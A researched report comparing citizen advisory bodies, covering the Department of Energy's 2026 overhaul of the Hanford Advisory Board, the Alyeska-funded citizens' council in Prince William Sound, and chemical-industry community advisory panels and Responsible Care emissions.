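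The kind of decision mattered too. The Rocky Flats level was part of an agreement that the department could not change without its regulators' consent, whereas the department could largely decide for itself which contractor to hire. A board that persuades a regulator is more likely to change a decision that requires the regulator's consent.

The delay the board feared lasted far longer than the BNFL contract. A plant at Hanford began turning tank waste into glass only in October 2025. It had treated 185,000 gallons by mid-August 2026, according to an interview with the reporter Anna King in *DOE overhauls the longtime Hanford Nuclear Reservation advisory board* (Frost, 2026). That is about 0.3 per cent of the 56 million gallons now in the tanks.

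### How the Hanford board worked before 2026

Until 2026, Hanford's board had the most independent structure of the department's local boards. It had 38 seats, 28 for particular interests or organisations and 10 for the public at large, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE plans to shrink Hanford board; state blasts move*. Local governments, unions, environmental groups, universities and tribal nations had places. Alternates brought the total to about 70 people.

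Local groups nominated their own representatives. Cary's *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* describes this as one way the board preserved its independence. A watchdog group could send its sharpest critic, and the Yakama Nation could send someone to speak for its government. Hanford's was therefore only partly a lay board, since many members were delegates rather than ordinary members of the public, and one came from Oregon's energy department.

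The Hanford Advisory Board's *Fiscal Year 2026 Work Plan and Calendar* describes the board as unique among the Department of Energy's local boards because it advised the EPA and Washington's Department of Ecology as well as the department itself. In the interview that Frost published, King said that all three agencies had to respond to advice on which the board reached consensus. Two regulators with legal powers over the clean-up therefore had to answer such advice even if the Department of Energy disliked it.

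The agencies still strongly influenced the agenda. Each year they drafted the work plan in consultation with the board's leaders, and the board could add a new issue only with the agencies' agreement. In the 2026 plan, the agencies requested advice on 13 topics. Five concern the clean-up or the land, including budget priorities, a state permit and future land use. The other eight concern communicating with the public or recruiting it, including open-house events, online messaging and tours of a historic reactor.

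Tank waste is Hanford's largest problem, but the requests about it mainly concerned public relations. The agencies asked the tank-waste subcommittee for advice only on how to build trust and community support after an agreement about the waste. They offered briefings on tank integrity and treatment for information only. The plan also encouraged the board to consider limited funding when it drafted advice. A board that kept to these requests would spend more time helping the agencies explain decisions than helping make them.

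### Losing members before losing seats

The groups chose their nominees, but the department's headquarters had to approve them, so the department could weaken the board without changing any rule. Cary reports that the department tried to impose term limits as early as 2012, which some members took as an attempt to remove people whose opinions it disliked. When it broadly enforced the limits in 2022, the board lost longtime members who knew the site well and drafted much of its advice.

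King told the radio host Dave Miller in August 2026 that the department had approved no new members since 1 October 2024. The agencies kept recruiting in the meantime. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Advisory Board Seeking New Members* (2026), a January press release with contacts at all three agencies, invited volunteers to apply. *Hanford advisory group warns membership delays may jeopardize its work* (Beaver, 2026) reported that by May one of the board's leaders was warning that it was close to being unable to function because federal authorities had not confirmed its membership.

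Term limits have an ordinary justification, since they stop a few people from holding seats for decades. The department also applies them to its other boards. Approvals may have been slow because the bureaucracy was overloaded. Susan Leckband, who helped lead the board for nearly two decades, believes the department had been weakening it for years by not appointing anyone. Whatever the motive, the right to nominate gave the groups little influence over the board's membership while the department could leave their nominees waiting.

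### The announcement of 12 August

On 12 August 2026 the department's Hanford manager, Ray Geimer, told a board meeting that the old structure would end on 1 October. The announcement was not on the agenda. Tom Sicilia, a board member from Oregon's energy department, told King (*US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board*, 2026) that there was a somber silence in the room.

| | Old model | Model announced for 1 October 2026 |
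|---|---|---|
| Size | 38 seats, plus alternates | About 20 members |
| How people become candidates | Groups nominate for most seats | Individuals apply |
| Who selects | Department headquarters approves nominees | The department and the White House |
| Whom members speak for | Mostly an interest or organisation | Themselves |
| Tribal nations | Seats as board members | Non-voting liaisons, or individuals who apply |
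| Who receives the advice | The department, the EPA and Washington state | The department |

Some reports describe a cut from 70 members to 20, but the 70 includes alternates. The number of seats fell from 38 to 20, a reduction of slightly under half.

In a letter of the same date, the department said it would withdraw within 60 days from the June 2008 memorandum under which the three agencies ran the board. The department said it was open to negotiating a new one. Exchange Monitor reports that the agencies had tried for months to revise the memorandum but failed to agree. The department's regulators therefore knew that some change was coming, though Washington state had not consented to this one.

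At the time of the announcement, the White House had 25 applications and was to choose 20 people, so it could reject only one in five from that pool. The new board's makeup therefore depended largely on who had applied and on any earlier screening of the applications.

### The department's reasons

The Department of Energy's *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026) gives three main reasons for restructuring the board. The new model would give more weight to people who live closest to Hanford, match the arrangements at the seven other sites with boards, and ensure compliance with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A spokesperson told King that members would bring their own experience and knowledge instead of filling seats "based on organizational affiliation".

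There is a respectable case for choosing members this way. Weeks compared both methods in 2000 and thought that boards chosen to reflect general interests might represent the wider public better than boards whose members represent particular organisations. But she thought that such members' lack of clear ties to a constituency made it harder for them to inform the public and bring opinions back. The new Hanford model is also closer to the usual idea of a lay board, because its members no longer sit as delegates.

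The board's outgoing chair, Susan Coleman, supported the change because the board worked by consensus, so members who objected to a proposal could keep the board from giving any advice. Cary gives the example of grouting, which means turning some of the tank waste into a concrete-like solid instead of glass. The department wants to do more of it, while Washington state accepts some grouting but opposes an important project. Some members refused to back grouting, so the board offered no advice on one of the most important choices at the site. Coleman also said that some people had declined a second term because they felt special interests dominated.

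Her complaint about consensus is convincing, but the department could have addressed it with majority votes and a written dissent, as the Fernald board did over on-site disposal. It did not need to take over the nominations or remove the regulators.

The appeal to local people is more doubtful. The department did not define "local", and Hanford's contamination threatens a river that flows past other communities in Washington and Oregon. Weeks also describes a "halo effect" that researchers had found around weapons sites, where nearby residents tend to be more receptive to nuclear activities than people further away, partly because they know the site and benefit from its jobs. A board drawn mainly from the nearest towns may therefore be less critical of the department, even if nobody selects its members for their opinions.

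Compliance with the Act, as the department stated it, is the weakest of the three reasons. The Act requires a fair balance of viewpoints but does not require members to sit as individuals. Congress passed the Act in 1972 and the Hanford board received its charter in 1994, although Cary describes the board as older than the Act. The department had run the board under the Act for 32 years, and its announcement did not identify any provision that the old membership violated.

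### The objections

Washington's Department of Ecology called the change the culmination of several years of "unilateral decide-announce-defend decision-making" and urged the Department of Energy to reconsider. Ecology valued the board as a place to hear an agreed position from people who otherwise disagreed. Over 32 years the board had sent the three agencies 326 pieces of advice, on subjects from missed deadlines to traffic safety.

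That total does not measure what the advice changed, as the tank-waste episode shows. When Dave Miller asked King what the board had accomplished, she mentioned the 326 pieces of advice and added that journalists often got their first sign of a problem at Hanford from the board's meetings, where agency officials had to report progress and answer questions. She feared that a smaller board would ask fewer questions. A board can have this kind of influence even when the sponsor rejects its recommendations, provided its members know enough to ask awkward questions.

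The tribes lost standing under the new model. The Yakama Nation, the Nez Perce Tribe and the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation, which are sovereign governments, had taken part as members. Now a tribal member with a vote speaks only for himself or herself, and an official tribal liaison has no vote. Rose Ferri, who represented the Yakama Nation, said she was "stunned". Gerry Pollet, a state legislator who runs the watchdog group Heart of America Northwest, called the arrangement "highly disrespectful".

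Nikolas Peterson, director of the watchdog group Hanford Challenge, said that the department had "wiped out the voices that hold them accountable". His organisation was losing its influence over a seat, and whether critics disappear from the board depends on whom the department appoints. But the old rules gave critical groups places whether or not the department liked their views. Now those views will be represented only if the department picks someone who shares them.

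Pollet also argued that the new board could harm the department itself. He said a panel chosen by the government would warn the department of fewer objections, so the department would be more likely to make decisions that lawsuits or elected leaders then block. Preventing this was a main reason for creating the boards. The Fernald board helped make a waste facility acceptable to its neighbours, which a hand-picked board would find much harder to do.

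The end of the 2008 memorandum may matter as much as the new membership. Weeks notes that state and federal regulators helped to empower the boards where they took an active part. Washington state and the EPA keep their legal powers at Hanford and can still read whatever the board publishes, but the board will no longer address its advice to them and they will no longer have to reply. The state said it remained committed to the board, although its reduced role would make this more difficult.

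### After 1 October

The department named none of the new members when it announced the change, and its later announcements do not make clear whether it has appointed them. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards*, a running list of news about its boards, mentioned no Hanford appointments or first meeting through 3 November. Its autumn entries cover an advisory board's letter about reusing federal assets and a virtual meeting of the local boards' chairs planned for 10 November. The department could have filled the seats without publicising it.

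The new board's first meeting should be easier to trace than its appointments, because the Act requires the department to announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It did so for the August session in the Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board, Hanford* (2026). The new members' names will show whether any of the old board's critics remain.

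Pollet has asked Washington state to set up its own board and make the department pay for it. The state had a Hanford board before the present one replaced it. With a state board, the department would no longer appoint the people who question it, and the board's advice would go straight to a regulator. But the board would still need the department's money and documents, and the state, which has its own disputes with the department over tank waste, would choose the members.

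## The citizens' council that watches the Alaska oil terminal

The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of oil companies, runs the oil terminal in Valdez, Alaska, and the trans-Alaska pipeline that feeds it. Alyeska pays for the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) under a contract that lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. Alyeska has no say in who sits on the council and does not control its charter, unlike the Department of Energy, which could remake the Hanford board because it controlled both the appointments and the charter.

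### From the spill to the council

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit Bligh Reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Some local people had already asked for a role in preventing such an accident. A timeline in PWSRCAC's oral history *Stories from a citizens' council* (2015) records that Rick Steiner, a marine conservation professor in the fishing town of Cordova, proposed a citizens' advisory group to Alyeska's president in late 1986. The company declined. In January 1988 a state senator introduced a bill to create a task force on environmental disputes. The bill died the same month, which the timeline attributes to industry lobbying.

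The city of Valdez tried to prepare for a spill by itself. In 1986 it set up a special district to buy containment booms and skimmers, and taxed Alyeska's property at a higher rate to pay for them. The tanker ran aground while a court case over the plan was still going on, and the courts eventually ruled against the city, according to Devens (2000), in *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil*. John Devens was the mayor of Valdez at the time and later became the council's executive director. He recalls that a city committee on oil spills, which included representatives of Alyeska, met only hours before the accident. Riki Ott, an activist from Cordova, told the members that a spill was bound to happen eventually.

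The spill led Alyeska to reverse its position. On 17 June 1989 a group of fishermen gave the industry a list of demands that included a citizens' oversight group, and Alyeska's president accepted them the same day. The campaigners had found a model at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Shetland, where a standing environmental group oversaw the industry. Steiner had visited the terminal in May.

Congress was rewriting the pollution laws at the same time, and Cordovans testified in favour of a citizens' group. The result was a section of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, now in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*. In its findings, Congress stated that "many people believe" one factor in the spill was complacency among the industry and government staff who were supposed to monitor the terminal and the tankers. PWSRCAC's *About the Council* puts this more strongly, crediting Congress with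 identifying complacency as "a root cause".

Congress thought that involving local citizens in spill planning could help combat complacency. Managers and inspectors who have gone years without an accident come under pressure to cut precautions that seem unnecessary, while people who fish in the Sound would be harmed by a mistake. But Devens also blames the public, writing that most Alaskans weren't paying attention before 1989. That is a reason to give the job to a standing body with a staff instead of relying on residents to stay alert.

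### The contract and the Act

The citizens incorporated as a nonprofit in December 1989 and signed their contract with Alyeska on 8 February 1990, six months before the Oil Pollution Act became law. The contract and the Act give the council similar powers because many of the same people worked on both, as PWSRCAC's *Oil Pollution Act 1990* explains.

Devens writes that the citizens won independence from Alyeska, a secure level of funding, an assurance that the council would continue to exist, and the same access to Alyeska's facilities as state and federal officials have. The clause quoted in PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* gives Alyeska no right to "any degree of control over the formation or operation of the corporation". In return, the council monitors the terminal and tankers, does research, and advises both Alyeska and the public.

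Having the same access as an official may have been worth less than it sounds. The agenda of an Alaska State Legislature hearing from around the time of the spill lists a talk by Dan Lawn, a field officer in the state's environment department, on his difficulty getting into the terminal.

The Act's standard design has a citizens' council that advises an association of four people, who represent the terminal's owners, the tankers' owners, the state and the federal government. If the association rejects or significantly changes a recommendation, it must give the council its reasons in writing within five days. Federal agencies must consult the council before taking substantive action on the terminal's permits. The companies need approved oil spill plans, and the approval lasts only while both bodies are funded.

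This duty to respond is stronger than anything the nuclear boards had, but it does not bind Alyeska. The Act treats all these requirements as satisfied if Alyeska has a contract to fund the existing citizens' group for the life of the pipeline and the President certifies each year that the group serves the Act's purposes and broadly represents the region. The Prince William Sound council has always operated under this alternative.

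The contract was meant to fill the gap. In early 1990 the Regional Citizens Advisory Committee, as the group then called itself, wrote that the contract would create "a formal and verifiable process" to ensure that Alyeska seriously considered the group's advice. A company can seriously consider advice and still reject it, and it doesn't have to explain why unless the process requires it.

The standard design still protects the council indirectly. Alyeska would gain little by breaking the contract, because it would lose the exemption and its spill plans would then depend on its funding a citizens' council anyway. No nuclear board has had this kind of protection, since the Department of Energy can end a board by declining to renew it.

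The Act also makes a council's function "advisory only" and bars any organisation it creates from suing anyone over matters the section covers, except to enforce a contract. The terminal's council existed before the Act, so it is unclear whether the ban on suing applies to it.

### Members and certification

The council has 19 member organisations: nine cities and boroughs, along with Alaska Native, fishing, aquaculture, environmental, recreation and business groups. Each appoints a representative to the board and can replace that person. Ten state and federal agencies and a research institute have non-voting seats, and Alyeska has no seat. Like the old Hanford board, the council is only partly a lay body, because its board members are delegates. But few of the founders knew much about preventing oil spills when they started.

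Members serve two-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Devens thinks this has been very important because the council remembers some oil issues better than the industry does. At Hanford, enforcing term limits removed members who had this kind of long memory.

The Coast Guard certifies the council each year. Guidelines from 2002 allow a shorter review in two years out of three and require a fuller one, with public comment, in the third, according to PWSRCAC's *Council recertified by Coast Guard*. In 2023 the Coast Guard reported receiving 76 comments on the council's application, all supportive. The latest certificate runs to 28 February 2027. The previous one ran only to February, but a government shutdown delayed the notice of recertification until late June 2026, according to PWSRCAC's *Council recertified by U.S. Coast Guard*.

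Certification gives the government some leverage over the council. In its questionnaire, the Coast Guard asks whether the council is building "cooperation rather than confrontation" with industry and government. The question follows from the Act, in which Congress complained of "continual mistrust and confrontation" around oil terminals. But because the council has to show every year how cooperative it is, it has a reason to start fewer disputes.

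### What the money buys

Alyeska paid the council about $4.27 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the council's application to the Coast Guard, *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (PWSRCAC, 2025). This is more than the Department of Energy spends each year on all eight of its nuclear boards combined. The first annual payment, in 1990, was $2 million. Much of the increase presumably reflects inflation, because the Act ties funding to consumer prices in Anchorage.

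Most of the money seems to pay for permanent staff and offices. The founders expected to need two employees, but by 2000 the council had 17 full-time positions, ten in Anchorage and seven in Valdez. The project proposals that PWSRCAC (2026) lists for fiscal year 2027 total about $1.4 million, roughly a third of what Alyeska paid in 2025.

Five volunteer committees do much of the technical work. They cover spill prevention and response, the terminal, shipping, science, and public education. Anyone may apply to join, and the board appoints the members. The committees propose projects each autumn. Staff and board members then score the proposals, and the council funds them roughly in order of rank until the money runs out. Projects that the Act requires, such as reviewing spill plans, do not have to compete for funding.

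Outside specialists carry out most of the studies. The council's application lists more than 30 reports completed in about three years, on subjects from corroding tanks to miscommunication between ships' officers. It also lists the universities, engineering firms and government scientists who worked on them. The council hires contractors in Juneau and Washington to follow legislation, and it sends observers to spill drills. Every morning Alyeska sends the council's staff reports on the tanker schedule and the availability of response vessels.

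The council also collects its own data. Since 1993 it has tested mussels, sediment and water near the terminal for oil pollution. After about 1,400 gallons of oil spilled from the terminal in April 2020, researchers compared mussels from the spill site with mussels from Valdez harbour and a control site. The oil in the mussels had declined by August, but their genes still showed signs of an effect. The researchers later expanded the work from 14 genes to more than 7,000, and the genes that differed between the sites included some linked to stress and immunity.

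Another study concerned the oily ballast water that tankers bring to the terminal, which treats it before releasing it into the sea. In 2023 the council reported that one step in the treatment, which uses dissolved air to remove small particles of oil, may produce oxygenated hydrocarbons. Regulators do not monitor these compounds or require anyone else to, and the usual tests for crude oil do not detect them. The Alaska council can often take its own measurements, whereas the Hanford board had to ask its sponsor for the figures on tank waste.

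### Vapours, tugs and weather

One of the council's first disputes concerned the air in Valdez. Oil gives off vapours as it flows into a tanker, and these contain benzene, which can cause cancer. The council began working on the problem around the start of 1991 and formally recommended that Alyeska install equipment to capture the vapours. The company replied that it would do so only if somebody traced a health risk to the terminal or the law required it.

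In November 1993 Alyeska announced that it would install the vapour controls. The two sides had just agreed in principle to a joint study of how much of the town's benzene came from tanker loading. But everyone expected federal rules to require the controls within about a year, which they did. The council may have sped up the decision, but Alyeska would probably have had to install the equipment soon anyway. The company won federal approval to equip only two of its four loading berths, and when Devens wrote in 2000, the council was still pressing for controls on more of them.

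The dispute over escort tugs is a stronger case for the council's influence than the vapour controls. In 1991 the council questioned whether the vessels that accompany loaded tankers could tow one that had lost power. It drafted a study proposal with the industry and government agencies, and shared the cost with the shipping companies. The study examined what the escorts could do, and led to new escort procedures, tighter restrictions and performance requirements. Devens does not describe what the shippers had already planned, so the size of the council's contribution is uncertain.

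The council also thought that Prince William Sound had too few weather stations for safe navigation. After a two-year campaign, Congress provided $500,000 in 1994, and the new equipment was in place by May 1995.

The same problem came back three decades later. Loaded tankers may not leave the Sound through Hinchinbrook Entrance when winds exceed 45 knots or waves exceed 15 feet. To apply this rule, the Coast Guard relies mainly on a federal weather buoy at Seal Rocks, which failed repeatedly from December 2023. The council raised the matter with Alaska's congressional delegation and helped draft a resolution that the state legislature passed in spring 2025. By June the buoy was working again. The council was also considering its own $50,000 weather station at Seal Rocks.

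In both weather campaigns, the council asked the federal government to pay for something that also helped the oil companies. Fernald's advice also saved its sponsor money. The vapour controls cost Alyeska money, and the company resisted them until a legal requirement was close. The tug restrictions are a partial exception, since shippers accepted tighter rules on their own operations after a study they had helped pay for.

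### Joint and separate studies

A joint study makes it harder for either side to dismiss the result. *Citizen Participation and Collaborative Environmental Management in the Marine Oil Trade* (Busenberg, 2007) treats Alaska's oil shipping as a case of collaborative management. The tug study and a larger project that followed it both fit that description.

British Petroleum invited the council to join a study of risks across the whole tanker system. The council, the shippers, Alyeska, the Coast Guard and the state worked on it for 18 months and finished in December 1996. The study produced eight recommendations, including changes to the escorts, better traffic management and measures against human error.

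The companies shared proprietary information with the participants. In exchange, the council's four representatives (three board members and the executive director) agreed not to pass some of it on to the rest of the council or the public. Some residents criticised the council for accepting this condition. They had a point, because the other members had to trust the conclusions without seeing all the information behind them. But if the council had refused, a study of risks in its own waters would have gone ahead without it.

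The council keeps full control of a study it commissions alone, but Alyeska, its sponsor, can more easily reject the findings. In early 2022 snow and ice badly damaged the vents on several of the terminal's crude oil tanks, shearing some off and letting vapours escape. In response to public concern, the council hired a specialist to estimate the emissions. Alyeska disagrees with his findings, but by November 2025 it had not specified what it thought was wrong. The council has offered to reconsider if the company provides more information. A joint study would have required both sides to agree on the data and methods before they knew the results.

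A dispute over the terminal's liners has continued even though both sides are testing the same thing. The asphalt liners, which are almost 50 years old, lie beneath the gravel around 14 crude oil tanks and are supposed to keep a spill from reaching the groundwater. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in them. In 2019 the council asked the state's environment department to make sure the liners would work.

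The liners lie under three to five feet of gravel, and digging them up could cause more damage, so the council commissioned research on how to test them in place. Its report, released in January 2023, recommended an electrical method that can find leaks through the gravel, and concluded that at least 20 per cent of the liner area needed testing for a reliable result. Alyeska tried the method in a pilot study in July 2024, which the council's experts reviewed. In February 2025 the state gave Alyeska until July 2026 to start inspections and until November 2028 to finish them.

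In August 2025 Alyeska switched to a method that involves flooding the area with water. The company may have had good engineering reasons, but the change meant the council had to begin a new review six years after its original recommendation. The council has helped keep the regulator's attention on the problem and supplied a usable test, but it could not make Alyeska use that test or finish sooner.

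### The 2023 safety assessment

Some current and former Alyeska employees brought safety concerns to the council, including a few about the damaged vents. The council hired Billie Garde, of the Washington law firm Clifford & Garde, to investigate. Her April 2023 report, *Assessment of Risks and Safety Culture at Alyeska's Valdez Marine Terminal*, documented unacceptable safety risks at the terminal, according to the council.

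Alyeska responded with internal reviews and hired an outside firm to audit safety. In November 2025, the company was still working to correct weaknesses identified in the reviews and audit. It planned to keep better records on process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and major leaks). The work also included extra training, a review of maintenance it had put off, and closer assessment of the risks of individual jobs.

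This is some of the best evidence that the council has influenced Alyeska. The company's own reviews confirmed the problems, and PWSRCAC describes the work to fix them as a response to Garde's recommendations. Alyeska might have done some of that work anyway after the vents failed. But employees had brought the council concerns they evidently didn't think the company was addressing, and the council could pay someone to follow up. A board that met a few times a year without staff or a research budget could have done little more than pass the concerns back to management.

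The assessment also reached Congress. In 2023 Alaska's two senators asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the Joint Pipeline Office, a group of state and federal agencies that oversees the pipeline and the terminal. The auditors reported in June 2025 and recommended that the agencies clarify their roles. The council welcomed this but thought the auditors had understated how far technical monitoring had declined since the office began. The council had been raising concerns about this decline for more than 15 years.

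The council says many, but not all, of the safety problems have been remedied. Experienced staff have left the terminal, gaps in government oversight remain, and employees still come to the council with worries. In August 2023, four months after Garde's report, a fire broke out near one of the large crude oil tanks. Alyeska investigated and traced it to equipment that was processing oily sediment. The council asked the company and the state fire marshal for a copy of the investigation report, but by November 2025 neither had supplied one.

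### Limits of the council's position

The council is more secure than the nuclear boards, but it still depends on Alyeska's money. The company cannot end the funding while oil flows, though the two sides renegotiate the amount every three years. For the 2027 fiscal year, the council postponed several projects partly for lack of funds. One was a $13,200 plan to measure benzene near the terminal, the subject of the council's early dispute with Alyeska. The council's own staff and board had also ranked the project low, so the delay is not evidence that the company blocked it. But in its planning memo, the council asks committees whether industry or regulators are likely to support or oppose each idea. This helps with planning, but it could also discourage people from proposing unwelcome research.

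The companies can also decline to act. In 2024 the council wrote to the shipping companies and regulators about tankers striking whales and pointed out the benefits of slower speeds. It then funded a thermal camera that can detect whales up to four nautical miles away and hoped to install it on a tanker in 2026. By November 2025 no shipping company had agreed to take it.

Sometimes the council and Alyeska want the same thing. Alyeska contracts about 350 vessels, many of them fishing boats, to help respond to oil spills. In 2023 the Coast Guard introduced an inspection requirement that would probably have forced many of these boats out of the programme. The council joined Alyeska and other response organisations in seeking an exemption. Losing the boats would have weakened the response to a spill, and the council exists to prevent that, although an outsider could see the joint request as a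 watchdog siding with its sponsor against a safety rule.

It is much harder to tell whether the council has prevented a major spill. The Sound has had no spill on the scale of the Exxon Valdez since 1989, but such spills are rare. If the chance of a major spill had been, say, 2 per cent a year and nobody had changed anything, the chance of getting through 37 years without one would still be 0.98³⁷, or about 47 per cent. Any improvement in safety would also have many causes, because the Oil Pollution Act also required a navigation light at Bligh Reef, better tracking of tankers, response equipment placed around the Sound and at least two practice exercises a year.

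The council wrote much of the evidence about its own work. Devens was its executive director when he described its early disputes, and the application to the Coast Guard was meant to win another year's certification. Alyeska's views mostly appear in the council's accounts of what the company agreed to or refused. The oral history includes an interview with Mark Hutton, who was a liaison for Alyeska's president, but he cautioned that memories of those years can be "colored by the hope of what you thought you were trying to do". The Coast Guard's certificates are independent evidence, but they show only that the council meets the Act's conditions, not that its advice has made the terminal safer.

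Some of the council's claims are easier to trust because they count against it. It says that it never received the fire report, that the liners are still untested and that Alyeska disputes the council's emissions study.

### Cook Inlet and the terminals without councils

The Act set up a second programme for Cook Inlet, west of the Sound, where a sister council monitors tankers, terminals and offshore oil facilities. It also works under a contract with the industry and needs yearly certification. Since 2014 the Act has required that the council receive at least $1.4 million a year; it previously capped the funding at $1 million. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Recertification of Cook Inlet Regional Citizens' Advisory Council* (2025) renewed the council's certification until 31 August 2026.

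Congress intended the two Alaskan councils as a trial and stated that other major US oil terminals should eventually have similar programmes. Steiner (1994) proposed a nationwide network, but by 2015, according to the council's president at the time, nobody had successfully reproduced the model outside southern Alaska. Alyeska had agreed to a citizens' council only after the largest oil spill the country had seen, while Congress was writing a law that would have required one.

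## Community panels run by chemical companies

Like Alyeska, the chemical industry began consulting its neighbours after a disaster. In December 1984 about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The community panels that followed in North America were mostly voluntary and lacked the contractually guaranteed funding that the Alaska council had.

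Canada's chemical producers developed a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1985, and American companies adopted their own version in October 1989, after the industry's reputation had fallen sharply. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. An accident at a careless firm therefore hurt careful firms too, and they could do little about it alone.

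The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered areas including pollution, process safety and community relations. The codes required firms to have certain procedures and staff but let them set their own targets. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the result. About a decade later, the association had not yet expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

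The panels were part of the programme's community work. Burton (1999), in *Community Advisory Panels*, a critical article first published in the newsletter PR Watch, traces them partly to Peter Sandman, a consultant who advised Dow Chemical that the industry needed ways to rebuild trust. The industry had two panels when its executives began drafting the American code. Lynn and Chess (1994), in *Community advisory panels within the chemical industry*, put the number at over 200, and Burton put it at about 375 five years later.

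### How a plant's panel works

Chemical companies use the term "community advisory panel" for a lay advisory board at one plant or a group of neighbouring plants. Around a dozen local people meet plant managers regularly to hear about operations and raise concerns. The company pays the running costs, which often include an outside facilitator's fee.

The EPA's *Appendix 1*, a set of case studies attached to a guide for companies and their neighbours, describes panels at four chemical and oil plants. Three of the accounts draw on research by Caron Chess and colleagues at Rutgers University. Frances Lynn and George Busenberg worked with her on the Shell study.

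| Plant | Panel began | Who chose the first members | Environmental groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohm and Haas, Bristol, Pennsylvania | 1986 | Plant managers | None |
| Vulcan, Wichita, Kansas | 1988 | A committee of leading figures from a dispute over an incinerator | Included |
| Sybron, Birmingham, New Jersey | 1989 | Nobody: the company invited every subscriber to its neighbourhood alert service | Excluded |
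| Shell, Martinez, California | 1990 | The mayor and a county supervisor chose five people, who recruited seven more | Two environmentalists, but not the groups campaigning against the company |

Rohm and Haas said its panel had no environmental groups because there were none in the immediate area. Sybron deliberately excluded them. Its public relations consultant called them "anti-groups", and managers hoped that residents who trusted the company would act as a buffer against activists. Sybron did invite the neighbourhood's most vocal critics, but none of them joined.

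A company's control over panel membership can weaken over time. Members of the Rohm and Haas panel now elect their own replacements, according to the EPA case study. At the Rubbertown Community Advisory Council, which serves a cluster of plants in Louisville, Kentucky, a membership committee recruits people to fill gaps in the roster. Company representatives take part, but only community members vote.

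Panels also differ in who controls the agenda. At Rohm and Haas, the members and the public affairs manager prepared it together. At Sybron, a company vice-president prepared it with other managers and did not always consult the panel's chair, although members could raise other subjects and invite their own speakers.

The company decides what to disclose, which gives it an advantage whoever chairs the panel. Shell did not fully explain a controversy over its vapour recovery system to its panel until the matter became public. It became more forthcoming after the members complained. Lucent Technologies, a microelectronics company that ran a similar group in Allentown, Pennsylvania, used the group's charter to exclude trade secrets, personnel matters and legal questions from discussion. Within those limits, openness did the company less harm than it feared. When the plant had a minor chemical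 spill, its managers panicked about telling the group, but the members responded by asking how the plant would prevent another one and offering suggestions.

Members often struggled with technical material. Sybron's managers were surprised by how few questions the panel asked about emissions, and one suspected that the members didn't know enough to ask more. Vulcan's organisers avoided this problem by choosing people with scientific backgrounds, which made the panel less of a lay body. Shell had a standing offer to pay for an independent expert. The case study credits the offer with increasing trust, but doesn't mention any study by such an expert.

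### Better communication and changed decisions

In surveys in the United States and Canada, panel members and company representatives judged how well their panels worked, including how well the panels communicated with the wider community and made the company aware of local concerns. Respondents rated the panels well on building trust between members and the company, and on helping the company anticipate what would worry people.

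These opinions come from people who had given their evenings to the panel or whose employer was paying for it. Trust among the people at panel meetings also may not spread to the wider community. Rohm and Haas surveyed the surrounding community in 1985, 1988 and 1990, and could not tell whether its outreach had improved people's view of the plant. Shell had hoped its panel members would carry messages to and from their neighbours, but the members refused because they did not want to look like company spokespeople.

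Changes to what a plant did are rarer in the case studies, and most are small. The clearest example is at Martinez, where Shell had spread asphalt on the ground near the plant to control erosion. After a neighbour complained and the panel nudged the company to act, Shell removed the asphalt and restored the area. Because Shell reversed something it had already done, this is better evidence of the panel's influence than a new measure the company might have been planning anyway. The neighbour's complaint alone might still have been enough to make Shell act, though.

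The Shell panel also persuaded the company to hold a public meeting early in the planning of a billion-dollar expansion, and commented on its landscaping and traffic flow. It helped bring about a yearly meeting at which all of Shell's regulators reported publicly on the plant's environmental performance, which gave people outside the panel a way to check what the company told them. At Bristol, Rohm and Haas took up the panel's suggestion to alert the local police dispatcher whenever something at the plant might prompt complaints or questions. Sybron's panel raised the problem of company trucks turning on private property, but the case study does not record whether they stopped doing so.

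Vulcan made a much larger decision when it dropped its plan for a hazardous waste incinerator soon after its panel formed. The panel may have contributed, but the company mainly cited cost. Local opposition had also been fierce before the panel existed, with public meetings turning into shouting matches, and it may have influenced the decision more than the panel did.

A panel can also stop making formal recommendations. Members at one meeting of the Shell panel agreed to oppose an environmental group's proposal for a county "community inspector", and Shell then cited their agreement at a public hearing. Members who had missed the meeting were angry, and one who had attended told the hearing that she had changed her mind. The panel decided to stop taking positions. This protected members from having Shell speak for them, but it also left the company with no recommendations to accept or reject.

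Some of the variation between panels probably comes from how people run them. Chess and Purcell (1999), in *Public participation and the environment*, reviewed studies of public meetings, workshops and advisory committees and concluded that the form of participation does not determine whether it succeeds. They found some support for the usual rules of thumb for running public participation well.

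### Whether Responsible Care cut emissions

King and Lenox examined whether Responsible Care made chemical firms cleaner. They used data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their releases of hazardous chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members of the programme.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 substances by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would be expected to release in a given year:

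relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and a firm counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

Members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, firms outside the programme improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace.

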